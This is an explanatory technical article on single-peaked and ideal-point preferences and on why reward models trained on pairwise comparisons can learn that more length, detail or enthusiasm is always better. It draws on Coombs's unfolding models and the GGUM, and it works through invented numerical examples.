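# Ideal-point preferences and satiation in reward models: why "more is better" goes wrong for length, detail and tone

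## Preferences that stop rising, and how reward models are trained

A reward model learns from human comparisons between responses to give each response a score. Developers use the scores to train a language model to write responses that people like. People care about many measurable quantities, or *attributes*, of a response, such as its length, level of detail, formality and enthusiasm. They often want a certain amount of an attribute and like a response less if it has more or less than that. But a reward model can learn only that more is better.

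In an invented example, a reader has a question best answered in 300 words. A 100-word answer is too thin to be useful. A 900-word answer contains what the reader needs, but the reader has to search for it. Length here stands for any attribute that has a right amount.

### Four shapes of preference

Suppose a person places value v(a) on amount a of some attribute, other things being equal. The preference is *monotone* if v either rises or falls over the whole range. For example, v plausibly rises over the whole range when a is the share of an answer's claims that are true, since few people want that share to be lower.

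The value may instead rise to a plateau. A reader who stops once the question is settled might find 900 words as good as 300, provided the useful part comes first. A *single-peaked* preference rises to one best amount, the *ideal point*, and falls beyond it, as it does for the reader who has to dig for the answer. v may also have more than one peak. Someone might want either a one-line answer or a full tutorial, but nothing in between. A model in which people and options lie on one line, and in which each person prefers the nearest option, cannot represent that taste, because no point on a line is closer to both ends than to the middle. *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (2024), the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of a psychologist who worked on such models, explains this.

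Satiation is easy to confuse with an ideal point. *Satiation* is the point at which more of an attribute stops adding value, whether value then stays level or falls. An ideal point is a satiation point after which value falls. Both differ from diminishing returns, where each addition adds less than the one before but still adds something. In Macmillan's *10.1 Utility*, an economics textbook chapter, Cassie gets less from each chicken wing than from the last, yet she keeps gaining for most of the range, and only the ninth wing makes her worse off. *The Effects of Bliss on Welfare Economics* equates "bliss points" with satiation, while political scientists use the same phrase for an ideal point. The distinction matters in training because extra words do no harm on a plateau, but each one past an ideal point makes the answer worse.

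The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 to analyse voting in committees. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, reports that Black expected to find them for numerical quantities such as the legal school-leaving age. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, gives the usual definition: of two options on the same side of the ideal point, a person prefers the closer one. The definition doesn't rank options on opposite sides, because preference may fall faster on one side than on the other. In the invented example, an ideal point of 300 words implies that 200 words beat 100 and that 500 beat 900. It doesn't imply that 100 beat 900, even though 100 is much closer to 300, and many readers would prefer an overlong answer to one too short to be useful. Ranking every pair of options by distance from the ideal point requires a stronger assumption, which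 Miller calls Euclidean preferences.

This looseness also limits what we can infer from a choice. If a reader picks 900 words over 100, under Miller's definition we can conclude only that the reader's ideal point is above 100 words.

Whether a preference appears to keep rising also depends on the range of options. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, defines a single-peaked curve as one whose slope changes sign at most once, from up to down. By that definition, a curve that rises throughout is also single-peaked, with its peak at the top end of the range. The reader who wants 300 words prefers the longer of any two answers between 50 and 250 words, so someone who saw only those choices couldn't tell that the preference stops rising at 300.

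### Training a reward model from comparisons

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. Lambert describes this training as largely a matter of style, where many attributes have an ideal amount.

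The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It makes the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to the difference of their scores. For a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a score function r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

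Each training example consists of a prompt, the response the annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. The loss for that example is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Minimising the average loss finds the scores under which the observed choices are most likely. The formula includes neither length nor any reason why the response was chosen.

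According to Lambert, developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. Developers commonly train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the formula assumes about annotators. Every response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the annotator's two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for every pair of responses. (A normal distribution would give the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model.) Assuming the same distribution for every pair fits poorly when annotators have different ideal points. If half the annotators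 like answers of 200 words and half like 600, their biases depend on length in a systematic way, and a single score can only be a compromise between the two groups.

Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models have few comparisons per response to learn from. In the chatbot arena, a public contest that ranks whole language models, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. A reward model instead has to learn a function from features of a response to a score. Its scores at lengths the annotators rarely saw then depend a good deal on the form of that function.

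### From scores to a changed policy

The *policy* is the language model that developers are training to earn reward. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the starting policy in the invented example produces the 100-word answer 30% of the time, the 300-word answer 50% and the 900-word answer 20%, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 1. Taking the highest-scoring of four draws raises the chance of getting the 300-word answer from 50% to 94%, because that answer is chosen whenever it appears at least once.

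Selection raises the average reward but also moves the output away from what the starting policy would have produced. The standard measure of this shift is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The bound is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64, so the divergence grows slowly as n increases.

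Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, write the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, as expected reward minus a charge for moving:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the charge, known as the KL penalty. Its purpose is to stop the policy from drifting too far and from earning high scores through flaws in the reward model. The policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

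π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

So the optimal policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. With the invented scores of 0, 2 and 1, the 300-word answer goes from 50% to 60% when β is 4, to 81% when β is 1 and to 99% when β is 0.25. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the scores have more influence on the policy. If the scores had risen with length throughout, the same formula would have favoured the 900-word answer most. This would be an example of *overshooting*, in which training pushes an attribute past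 the ideal point, so that reward rises while true preference falls.

Best-of-n selection and KL-constrained reinforcement learning are closely related. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n comes close to the KL-constrained optimum as responses get longer and n grows exponentially with their length, in an idealised setting where the optimal policy factors into independent parts. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same connection and uses the same bound of log n − (n − 1)/n. A reward model that scores length wrongly will therefore cause problems under either method. However, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas the exp(r/β) weighting in reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between them, so stretching the scores changes the outcome of reinforcement learning but not of best-of-n.

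Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the separate reward model with a reward defined by the policy's own probabilities. As Amini and colleagues explain, the formula for π* can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy: r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and developers can apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy.

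### Where monotonicity enters

None of this requires the score to rise with length. The Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into a probability, but it doesn't restrict how each response is scored. For example, answers of 100, 300 and 900 words can have scores of 0, 2 and 1, which peak at 300 words. The function σ always rises, but its input is the difference between two scores, not the number of words.

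This literature also uses "monotonic" in a second sense that is easily confused with the first. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to a monotonic transformation, because ranking responses correctly is enough to identify the better one. Such a transformation stretches or compresses the scale of the scores but doesn't change which length scores highest.

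A *monotone reward*, one that keeps rising (or keeps falling) with an attribute over the whole range reachable in training, must have another source. The simplest is a score that is linear in the attribute. Sun and colleagues trace this form to work by Springall in 1973, which made the score a weighted sum of measured features and so turned the Bradley–Terry model into logistic regression on the differences between two sets of features. If length is one of the features, adding 200 words changes the score of a 100-word answer by as much as that of a 700-word one.

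Suppose that in the invented example a great many readers compare each pair of answers equally often, and that their choices follow the scores 0, 2 and 1. The best-fitting straight line then rises by about 0.05 points per 100 words, and its predictions look like this:

| Pair of answers (invented) | Readers who prefer the longer | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 300 words | 88% | 52% |
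| 300 and 900 words | 27% | 57% |
| 100 and 900 words | 73% | 59% |

Because the longer answer wins two of the three pairs, the slope is positive, and the model gets the comparison between 300 and 900 words backwards. More data of the same kind would not help, because a straight line has no peak. A more flexible curve would fit better. Sun and colleagues mention spline models (curves joined from several pieces) from 1993, and even adding a squared term would reproduce all three percentages exactly. But a squared term forces the curve to be symmetric, which here would put the peak near 540 words, so a model can correctly predict every comparison in its training data and still be wrong about the ideal point.

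Modern reward models are nonlinear in length. Their last layer is linear, but it acts on the network's internal state, which is a complicated function of the text and could well track how close an answer comes to a suitable length. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) predicts preference probabilities with an error that shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, provided the true preferences are smooth enough. But this guarantee covers only average error over responses like those in the training data. The error bound falls roughly as n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is now the number of comparisons, k reflects the smoothness of the true preferences and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, so it falls very slowly when the embedding has a thousand dimensions or more.

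A flexible network can therefore still learn a monotone reward because of its data. If every comparison in the invented example is between a 100-word answer and a 300-word one, the longer answer wins 88% of the time, and a score that keeps rising with length fits this as well as one that peaks at 300 words. By Miller's definition, these choices show only that the ideal point is above 100 words. The score at 900 words then depends on how the network extrapolates, and reinforcement learning may lead the policy to write answers of that length even though no annotator judged one.

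A correction applied afterwards can also introduce a straight line. *Length bias* is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher than their quality warrants, and one obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed amount for every word. This assumes that the unwarranted part of the score rises in a straight line with length, and it penalizes the useful words from 100 to 300 at the same rate as the padding from 300 to 900. With the invented scores of 0, 2 and 1 for answers of 100, 300 and 900 words, any penalty above 1 point per 100 words ranks the 100-word answer first.

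## Why liking for a quantity rises and then falls

A reader can want more words up to 300 and fewer after that because they want both to learn more and to spend less time reading, and the two wishes balance at 300 words. They need not have any special taste for 300-word answers. In 1977 Coombs and George Avrunin published a theory of single-peaked preferences built on conflicts of this kind. Its abstract, given in *Publications of George Avrunin*, lists preference, aesthetic appreciation, degree of interest and the intensity of attitudes among the things that often rise to one peak and then fall.

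According to Amos Tversky's memoir of Coombs for the National Academy of Sciences, Coombs wanted to derive the single peak from simpler principles about pleasure and pain rather than assume it. He proposed two principles, "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". Each further helping of something good adds less than the one before, and each further helping of something bad hurts more.

### From two principles to one peak

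Let b(x) be the benefit of amount x of an attribute and c(x) its cost, so that the value is v(x) = b(x) − c(x). If good things satiate, b is concave: its graph bends downwards, and a straight line between two points on the graph never lies above it. If bad things escalate, c is convex: its graph bends upwards, and such a line never lies below it. Take any two amounts x and y, and an amount between them, z = t·x + (1 − t)·y, with t between 0 and 1. Then

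b(z) ≥ t·b(x) + (1 − t)·b(y)

c(z) ≤ t·c(x) + (1 − t)·c(y)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

v(z) ≥ t·v(x) + (1 − t)·v(y)

so v is concave too. The right-hand side is a weighted average of v(x) and v(y), which can't be smaller than the lower of the two. An amount between two others is therefore never worse than both of them. That rules out a valley, and without a valley there can't be two separate peaks.

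The proof doesn't show where the peak lies. On a smooth curve, a peak inside the range comes where one more unit does as much harm as good. If an extra unit still does more good than harm at the top of the range, v rises throughout, and if it does more harm than good from the start, v falls throughout. The peak may also be flat, with a span of amounts that are equally good.

The two assumptions are sufficient but stronger than necessary. The harm can grow at a constant rate, or even level off, as long as the benefit of each extra unit keeps shrinking relative to the harm that unit adds.

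### The invented example as a curve

Suppose that for the reader in the invented example an answer of x words has the value

v(x) = 10·ln(x) − x/30

Doubling the length adds about 6.9 points of benefit, whether the answer grows from 50 words to 100 or from 450 to 900. Every 30 words also subtract one point. At a length of x words, one more word therefore adds about 10/x points and subtracts 1/30 of a point. The two are equal at 300 words, where the net score peaks. At 100 words the next word adds three times as much as it subtracts, and at 900 words it adds only a third as much as it subtracts.

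Near the peak a simpler formula will do. The second derivative of v is −10/x², which equals −1/9,000 at 300 words, so a Taylor expansion gives

v(x) ≈ constant − (x − 300)²/18,000

where the constant is about 47. The table compares the two formulas.

| Length (invented example) | Points below the peak, exact curve | Points below the peak, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 200 words | 0.7 | 0.6 |
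| 300 words | 0 | 0 |
| 400 words | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 900 words | 9.0 | 20.0 |

The quadratic is close to the exact curve between 200 and 400 words but far from it at 900. It also treats 200 and 400 words as equally good, whereas the exact curve falls faster on the short side. Later calculations with the invented example still use the quadratic because it is the simplest formula with an ideal point and most smooth curves are approximately quadratic near their peak. Both formulas rank the 100-word answer above the 900-word one, so they describe a different reader from the one with scores of 0, 2 and 1, though both readers have an ideal point of 300 words.

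The curve is quite flat near its peak. If readers choose by the Bradley–Terry rule with the quadratic as their score, they pick a 300-word answer over a 400-word one only 64% of the time. When two answers are both about the right length, an annotator's choice between them is only weak evidence of which length is better.

### Benefits and costs of four attributes

The benefit of a longer answer is the information in the extra words. Measurements in *Remembered as Brief* (2026) suggest that this benefit flattens. The researchers compared answers that models wrote with and without a cue that the user prefers short ones, and counted the critical and optional items in each. With the cue, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank from 478 words to 84, but its answers still included 70% of the critical items, compared with 88% without the cue. Its coverage of optional items fell from 45%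 to 23%. Nearly 400 more words therefore added only 18 percentage points to its coverage of critical items. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash also cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, although the researchers had predicted that models would cut both equally.

Length doesn't explain the whole drop, since Gemini's cued answers missed critical items about 10 percentage points more often than uncued answers of the same length. The counts also measure what the answers contain, not how much readers value it.

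*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called YapBench, argues that needless words require more reading, scrolling and mental effort from users, and use more energy and money. Energy use and price grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model generates), which gives a straight-line penalty like x/30. But readers who don't pay for the tokens have little reason to consider energy or price, so annotators' choices may reflect only the effort of reading.

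*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much length hurts a reader. When students talked to an AI tutor, each extra 100 words in a response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. The researchers didn't vary the length themselves, so the students' confusion may have led to the longer explanations.

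In the same study, among responses of equal length, those with more concrete detail were associated with better understanding. Adding detail usually adds words, so when a tutor explains more fully, the extra length may offset some of the benefit of the detail.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people evaluated a language model's wrong answers most accurately when the answers were of medium length. The estimated chance that a participant responded correctly was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. These figures measure accuracy rather than liking, and people may like an answer whose mistakes they have missed. The study also compared only three broad groups of lengths, so it can't show where the best length lies.

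A plausible reason that liking for detail eventually falls is that too much detail makes the main point harder to find. Some rating scales already reflect this trade-off. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a five-point verbosity scale with the right amount of detail in the middle. A reply scores one point below the middle if it is correct but could use more context or practical detail, and one point above if it has unnecessary detail, mild repetition or tangents. Using such a scale assumes that a right amount exists without testing whether it does.

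The explanations for formality and enthusiasm are only arguments. Formal wording can convey care and suit a serious subject, but too much of it makes an answer stiff and distant. Enthusiasm can encourage a reader, but too much sounds insincere.

Measuring these effects is difficult because attributes tend to change together. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and how much it tailored its answers to the user. The tailored answers averaged about 119 words and the others about 98, and the warm answers were easier to read than the neutral ones. The researchers therefore couldn't separate the effects of warmth and tailoring from those of length and readability.

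### Why the peak moves

If the value of x words is k·ln(x) − c·x, where k scales the value of the information and c is the burden of reading each word, the peak is at k/c words. In the invented example, k is 10 and c is 1/30, so the peak is at 300 words. A question that makes information twice as valuable doubles k and moves the peak to 600. If a reader is in a hurry and finds each word twice as burdensome, c doubles and the peak falls to 150.

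Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences between responses, annotators rate verbosity relative to the length they would expect from the prompt. "Yes" is a succinct reply to a yes-or-no question, while a reply that also restates the question and explains the answer is verbose. Two responses of the same length to different prompts can therefore get opposite ratings. A reward model that used only word count couldn't reproduce these ratings, whatever curve it fitted to length.

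Readers also differ, and averaging their ratings can produce a peak that no individual reader has. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) had 30 people rate how much they liked computer-generated greyscale images. Average liking rose and then fell as the images became more complex, but this inverted U came from combining people with different curves, including a group whose liking simply fell with complexity. As with benefits and drawbacks within one person, averaging a rising curve that flattens with a falling curve that steepens can produce a peak in the middle even though neither curve has one. So a group that likes 300-word answers best on average may consist of some readers who want as few words as possible and others who want as many as possible.

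The ideal amount also depends on what a person has just had. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, applied this idea to soft drinks. In her model the ideal point belongs to a person's accumulated stock of an attribute such as sweetness, and not to a single drink. Each drink adds to the stock, which then dwindles through digestion or forgetting. The contribution of an attribute to the value of the next drink is

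−w · (stock + amount in the drink − ideal)²

where w is the importance of the attribute. McAlister asked 36 business students to keep diaries of their soft drinks for 81 days. She fitted the model to the first 50 days and used it to predict choices in the last 30, and it did better than a model that treated each choice as independent of earlier ones. It did so even though she had to pick an arbitrary rate at which the stocks dwindle.

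The model also applies to a conversation. Suppose the invented reader's ideal is 300 words in total on a question, and the reader has already read and remembers 200. The best length for the next answer is then 100 words. McAlister shows that an analyst who ignores the stock will underestimate the ideal point by exactly the size of the stock. Here the stock is the 200 remembered words, so an analyst who looked only at the second answer would put this reader's ideal at 100 words.

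### When there is no single peak

Value falls beyond some point only if the extra amount has a drawback. For a reader who stops once the question is settled, extra text has none, so value stays level. McAlister also allows for an ideal point beyond any amount a person can reach, so the fall never appears.

An older psychological theory, Daniel Berlyne's, gives another reason to expect liking to fall. As *Free-Energy Model of Emotion Potential* summarises it, novelty and complexity cause arousal, which is pleasant when moderate and unpleasant when extreme. Liking therefore follows an inverted U, called the Wundt curve. *Examining Complexity across Domains* cites studies of pictures and music that found this curve, but also a considerable number that found a straight line or no clear relationship. According to *Berlyne Revisited*, the disagreement is mostly about liking, since even studies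 that did not find the inverted U found that people reported more arousal as stimuli became more complex or novel. The review *Too Much of a Good Thing* argues that psychologists have overlooked many other cases in which a positive trait or experience becomes harmful at high levels. A fall seems common enough to be worth checking for, but it can't be assumed for any given attribute.

Liking can have two peaks if the penalty for length jumps. Suppose another invented reader gets the same benefit of 10·ln(x) but loses 1/150 of a point per word, plus a further 20 points on any answer over 50 words, because reading it means stopping other work. A 50-word answer is then worth 38.8 points, a 300-word answer 35.0 and a 1,500-word answer 43.1. This reader likes the 1,500-word answer most and the 300-word answer least. The benefit still satiates, but the penalty is no longer convex, so the proof doesn't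 apply.

Coombs and Avrunin (1988), in *The Structure of Conflict*, expect single peaks for simple options, such as the amount of sugar in coffee, and often several peaks for complex ones, such as the choice of a college. When there is only one peak, as with shower temperature, a person can find it by turning the handle in whichever direction feels better. The same method can stop at a lower peak when there are several. Someone who starts from 50-word answers for the invented reader and tries slightly longer ones will see the value drop, and may never discover that 1,500 words would be better.

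The best amount of one attribute can depend on the amount of another. Coombs and his wife, the demographer Lolagene Coombs, studied how many sons and daughters people in many countries wanted. As Tversky reports in the memoir, ideal points for the total number of children and for the balance between the sexes described these preferences better than separate ideal points for boys and for girls. The best number of boys depends on how many girls there are. Similarly, the best number of examples in an answer may depend on how many claims it makes, in which case the number of examples has no ideal point of its own.

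Avrunin's abstract gives a general result from the 1977 theory: a single peak is "inevitable" with one component and "quite likely" with two, but must be contrived with three or more. The proof for b(x) − c(x) still holds with any number of benefits and costs if each depends on x alone and has the right curvature, but real options rarely meet those conditions.

With two components, such as usefulness and reading time, we can discard every answer that is both less useful and slower to read than another. The remaining answers can be ordered so that more useful ones always take longer to read. If we add friendliness as a third component, the remaining answers no longer have a single natural order. Preference may rise and fall several times as answers get longer, because their usefulness and friendliness also vary. An ideal length is therefore easiest to defend for answers that differ in little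 except length, and two answers that a language model writes to the same prompt usually differ in much more.

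## How unfolding models place people and options on one scale

*Unfolding models* are statistical models in which people prefer or endorse what lies near their own ideal point. A reader's ideal length is a length, so it can go on the same line as the lengths of the answers. Coombs began building a theory of measurement on this idea at Harvard in 1948. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, his rule was that a person prefers one option to another exactly when the first is closer to their ideal point. Miller calls this stronger assumption Euclidean preferences.

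In the invented example, a reader with an ideal point of 300 words might see answers of 100, 200, 350 and 800 words. If we draw the line of lengths on a strip of paper and fold it at 300, the short side lies on top of the long side. The 350-word answer is then 50 words from the fold, the 200-word answer 100, the 100-word answer 200 and the 800-word answer 500. The reader ranks the answers by distance from the fold, closest first: 350, 200, 100, 800. Coombs's method works in reverse, starting with many people's rankings and unfolding them to recover the line.

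### From rankings back to the line

Which of two answers a reader prefers depends on whether their ideal point is above or below the *pair midpoint*, the average of the two lengths. Given answers of 100 and 200 words, readers prefer the shorter one if their ideal point is below 150 words and the longer one if it is above. Four answers of 100, 200, 350 and 800 words make six pairs, with midpoints at 150, 225, 275, 450, 500 and 575 words. These midpoints divide the scale into seven regions, each with its own ranking of the four answers.

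| Ideal point (invented example) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 150 words | 100, 200, 350, 800 |
| 150 to 225 | 200, 100, 350, 800 |
| 225 to 275 | 200, 350, 100, 800 |
| 275 to 450 | 350, 200, 100, 800 |
| 450 to 500 | 350, 200, 800, 100 |
| 500 to 575 | 350, 800, 200, 100 |
| Above 575 | 800, 350, 200, 100 |

There are 24 ways to rank four answers, and eight of them are single-peaked. In a single-peaked ranking, the worst answer must be the shortest or the longest, the next worst must be the shortest or longest of those that remain, and so on, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rankings. The single-peaked ranking missing from the table is 200, 350, 800, 100. A reader could easily hold it, for example someone who likes 200 words best and finds 100 words useless. But no ideal point produces it by distance, because preferring 200 words to 350 requires an ideal point below 275, and preferring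 800 to 100 requires one above 450.

The restriction tightens as the number of options grows. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Only 512 of these rankings are single-peaked along a given line, and at most 46 are possible once the options' positions on that line are fixed. If a large group's rankings all came from one such set of 46, that would be hard to explain without a common scale.

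Coombs also showed how to work out the order of the options from the rankings alone. Every ranking in the table puts the 100-word or the 800-word answer last, so those two must be the ends of the line. The rankings that start at one end and finish at the other list all four answers in order. An analyst could therefore sort the answers by length without counting the words, but wouldn't know which end was the long one.

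The rankings also contain some information about spacing. Someone who ranks the answers 350, 200, 100, 800 has an ideal point above the midpoint of 200 and 350 but below the midpoint of 100 and 800. So 200 + 350 must be less than 100 + 800, which means the gap from 100 to 200 is smaller than the gap from 350 to 800. This kind of scale orders some of the distances between options. The National Academy of Sciences memoir places it between a bare ordering and a scale with equal units.

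Coombs's rule doesn't allow for the inconsistent choices people make. In Amsterdam in 1955–56, he ran an experiment on choices between shades of grey. It showed some of this randomness, and also that a model needs to allow for each person's idea of a perfect grey. Later unfolding models replace the fixed rule with probabilities.

### A model for ratings

*The Generalized Graded Unfolding Model* (Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin, 1998; journal version 2000) describes an unfolding model for ratings, known as the GGUM. It is based on the observation that people can reject the same statement for opposite reasons. Merhof and Meiser (2024), in *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes*, give the example of a statement that current environmental regulations are adequate. Some people disagree because they want stricter rules and others because they want looser ones, but the questionnaire records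 the same answer for both. On a scale of environmental awareness, the first group is above the statement and disagrees "from above", while the second disagrees "from below".

Let the ratings run from 0, the strongest disagreement, to K, the strongest agreement. The probability that a person gives rating y is

P(y) = [B(y) + A(y)] / Σ [B(j) + A(j)], with the sum taken over j = 0, 1, …, K

B(y) = exp{λ[y(θ − δ) − T(y)]}

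A(y) = exp{λ[(M − y)(θ − δ) − T(y)]}

Here θ is the person's ideal point and δ is the statement's position on the same scale. The discrimination λ sets how sharply ratings change with the distance between θ and δ. Each statement has thresholds ξ₁, …, ξ_K, which determine how close a person must be to use each rating. T(y) is the sum ξ₁ + … + ξ_y, with T(0) = 0, and M is 2K + 1. B(y) is the weight of giving rating y from below, and A(y) is the weight of giving it from above. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

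With only two ratings, disagree and agree, K is 1 and M is 3. The terms multiply θ − δ by 0, 1, 2 and 3, which correspond to four hidden responses: disagree from below, agree from below, agree from above, and disagree from above. As θ rises, a person moves through these in order. The model then folds the response scale by adding the terms for the two kinds of agreement, and likewise for the two kinds of disagreement.

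Suppose the statement in the invented example is "The answer to this question should be about 300 words long". Measure length in hundreds of words, so that δ = 3, and let λ = 1 and ξ₁ = −2. The probability of agreeing is 88% for a reader with an ideal point of 300 words, 53% for readers with ideal points of 100 and 500 words, and 12% for a reader with an ideal point of 700 words. Nearly all of that last reader's disagreement comes from above, meaning that 300 words is too short for them.

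A *dominance model* instead assumes that people higher on the scale are always more likely to respond positively. For two ratings, a common version is P(agree) = σ(α(θ − b)), where α is the discrimination and b is the position at which the probability of agreeing is 50%. This suits ability tests, where better students are more likely to get any given question right. It also suits the statement "The answer should be at least 300 words long", since the more words readers want, the more likely they are to agree.

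These curves describe how agreement with one statement varies across people, whereas a reward model has to describe how one reader's liking varies across answers. The GGUM can do both because it depends on position only through the difference θ − δ. Lengthening an answer by 100 words therefore has the same effect as lowering the reader's ideal point by 100 words, provided the answers have the same λ and thresholds.

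Estimating all these quantities takes a lot of data. In simulations, Roberts and colleagues needed about 750 respondents to estimate the statements' parameters accurately, and about 20 statements with six possible ratings each to locate a person accurately.

The GGUM is also rigid. In *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, Lei and Rodriguez (2026) object that it forces the curve to be symmetric, so being 200 words below the statement must have the same effect as being 200 words above it. It also can't represent a statement that people at both extremes agree with, and rewording a statement as its negative changes the respondents' estimated positions. In their alternative, every rating above the lowest has two points of attraction on the line, which need not be equally far from the centre. The symmetry is a serious limitation for length, because answers that are too short cause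 readers different problems from answers that are too long.

### Comparisons between two answers

To get an unfolding model for choices between two responses, let the value of an answer of x words be

v(x) = −(x − θ)²/s

where s is a positive scale. A larger s makes the curve flatter. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the log-odds of preferring an answer of a words to one of b words are then

log-odds(a over b) = v(a) − v(b) = [(b − θ)² − (a − θ)²]/s

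The difference of two squares factors, which gives

log-odds(a over b) = (a − b)(2θ − a − b)/s

Lei and Rodriguez use the same factoring in their model, with normally distributed noise in place of Bradley–Terry's logistic noise. Writing m for the pair midpoint (a + b)/2 makes the result easier to read:

log-odds(a over b) = 2(a − b)(θ − m)/s

A reader prefers the longer of two answers when the midpoint between their lengths is below the reader's ideal point, and the shorter one when it is above. When the midpoint equals the ideal point, the reader is indifferent, however far apart the two lengths are.

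For the invented reader, θ is 300 and s, the scale of the quadratic approximation to that reader's value curve, is 18,000. The log-odds of preferring 200 words to 100 are 100 × 300/18,000 = 1.67, a probability of 0.84. The log-odds of preferring 500 words to 400 are 100 × (−300)/18,000 = −1.67, a probability of 0.16. A score linear in length would predict the same probability for both pairs.

Expanding the formula turns it into an ordinary logistic regression with two predictors:

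log-odds(a over b) = (2θ/s)(a − b) − (1/s)(a² − b²)

If the coefficients are c₁ and −c₂, the ideal point is c₁/(2c₂). In the invented example they are 1/30 and −1/18,000, which gives 300 words. The method needs pairs with different midpoints. If every pair had a midpoint of 150 words, a reader with θ = 300 and s = 18,000 would make the same choices as one with θ = 450 and s = 36,000, so collecting more such pairs wouldn't distinguish them.

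### A very distant ideal point

A monotone preference is a limiting case of this model. Let the ideal point θ grow, and let s grow in proportion so that 2θ/s stays equal to a constant w. The log-odds become

w(a − b) − w(a² − b²)/(2θ)

As θ increases, the second term shrinks to zero and leaves w(a − b), the Bradley–Terry model with a score that rises by w for every word. If s stayed fixed, the reader would become increasingly certain to choose the longer answer. Moving θ towards minus infinity likewise gives a preference for shorter answers.

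The table starts from the invented reader, for whom w is 1/30, and moves the ideal point away.

| Ideal point (invented example) | Scale s | 200 words preferred to 100 | 500 words preferred to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 18,000 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000 words | 60,000 | 94% | 86% |
| 10,000 words | 600,000 | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| No limit | No limit | 96.6% | 96.6% |

With an ideal point of 10,000 words, the model makes almost the same predictions as a monotone one for answers of ordinary length. An estimate that high therefore shows only that the data contain no sign of preference falling as answers get longer, not that anyone wants 10,000 words.

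A peak inside the range of the data can also be misleading, because the model includes straight lines as a limit but not other curves that rise throughout. Suppose the value a reader places on an answer of x words is proportional to ln(x), which never stops rising. A quadratic that matches this curve exactly at 100, 300 and 900 words peaks at 800, so it wrongly predicts that the reader prefers 800 words to 900. A fitted ideal point needs support from comparisons in which people prefer the shorter answer.

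### More than one attribute

Coombs's theory also allows people and options to be points in a space of several dimensions. For answers with attributes x₁, x₂ and so on, a natural extension is a weighted squared distance:

v(x) = −Σ wₖ(xₖ − θₖ)²

Each attribute k has its own ideal point θₖ and a weight wₖ, which sets how much a departure from the ideal matters. The log-odds for a pair are then a sum of terms like the one for length:

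log-odds(a over b) = Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)(2θₖ − aₖ − bₖ)

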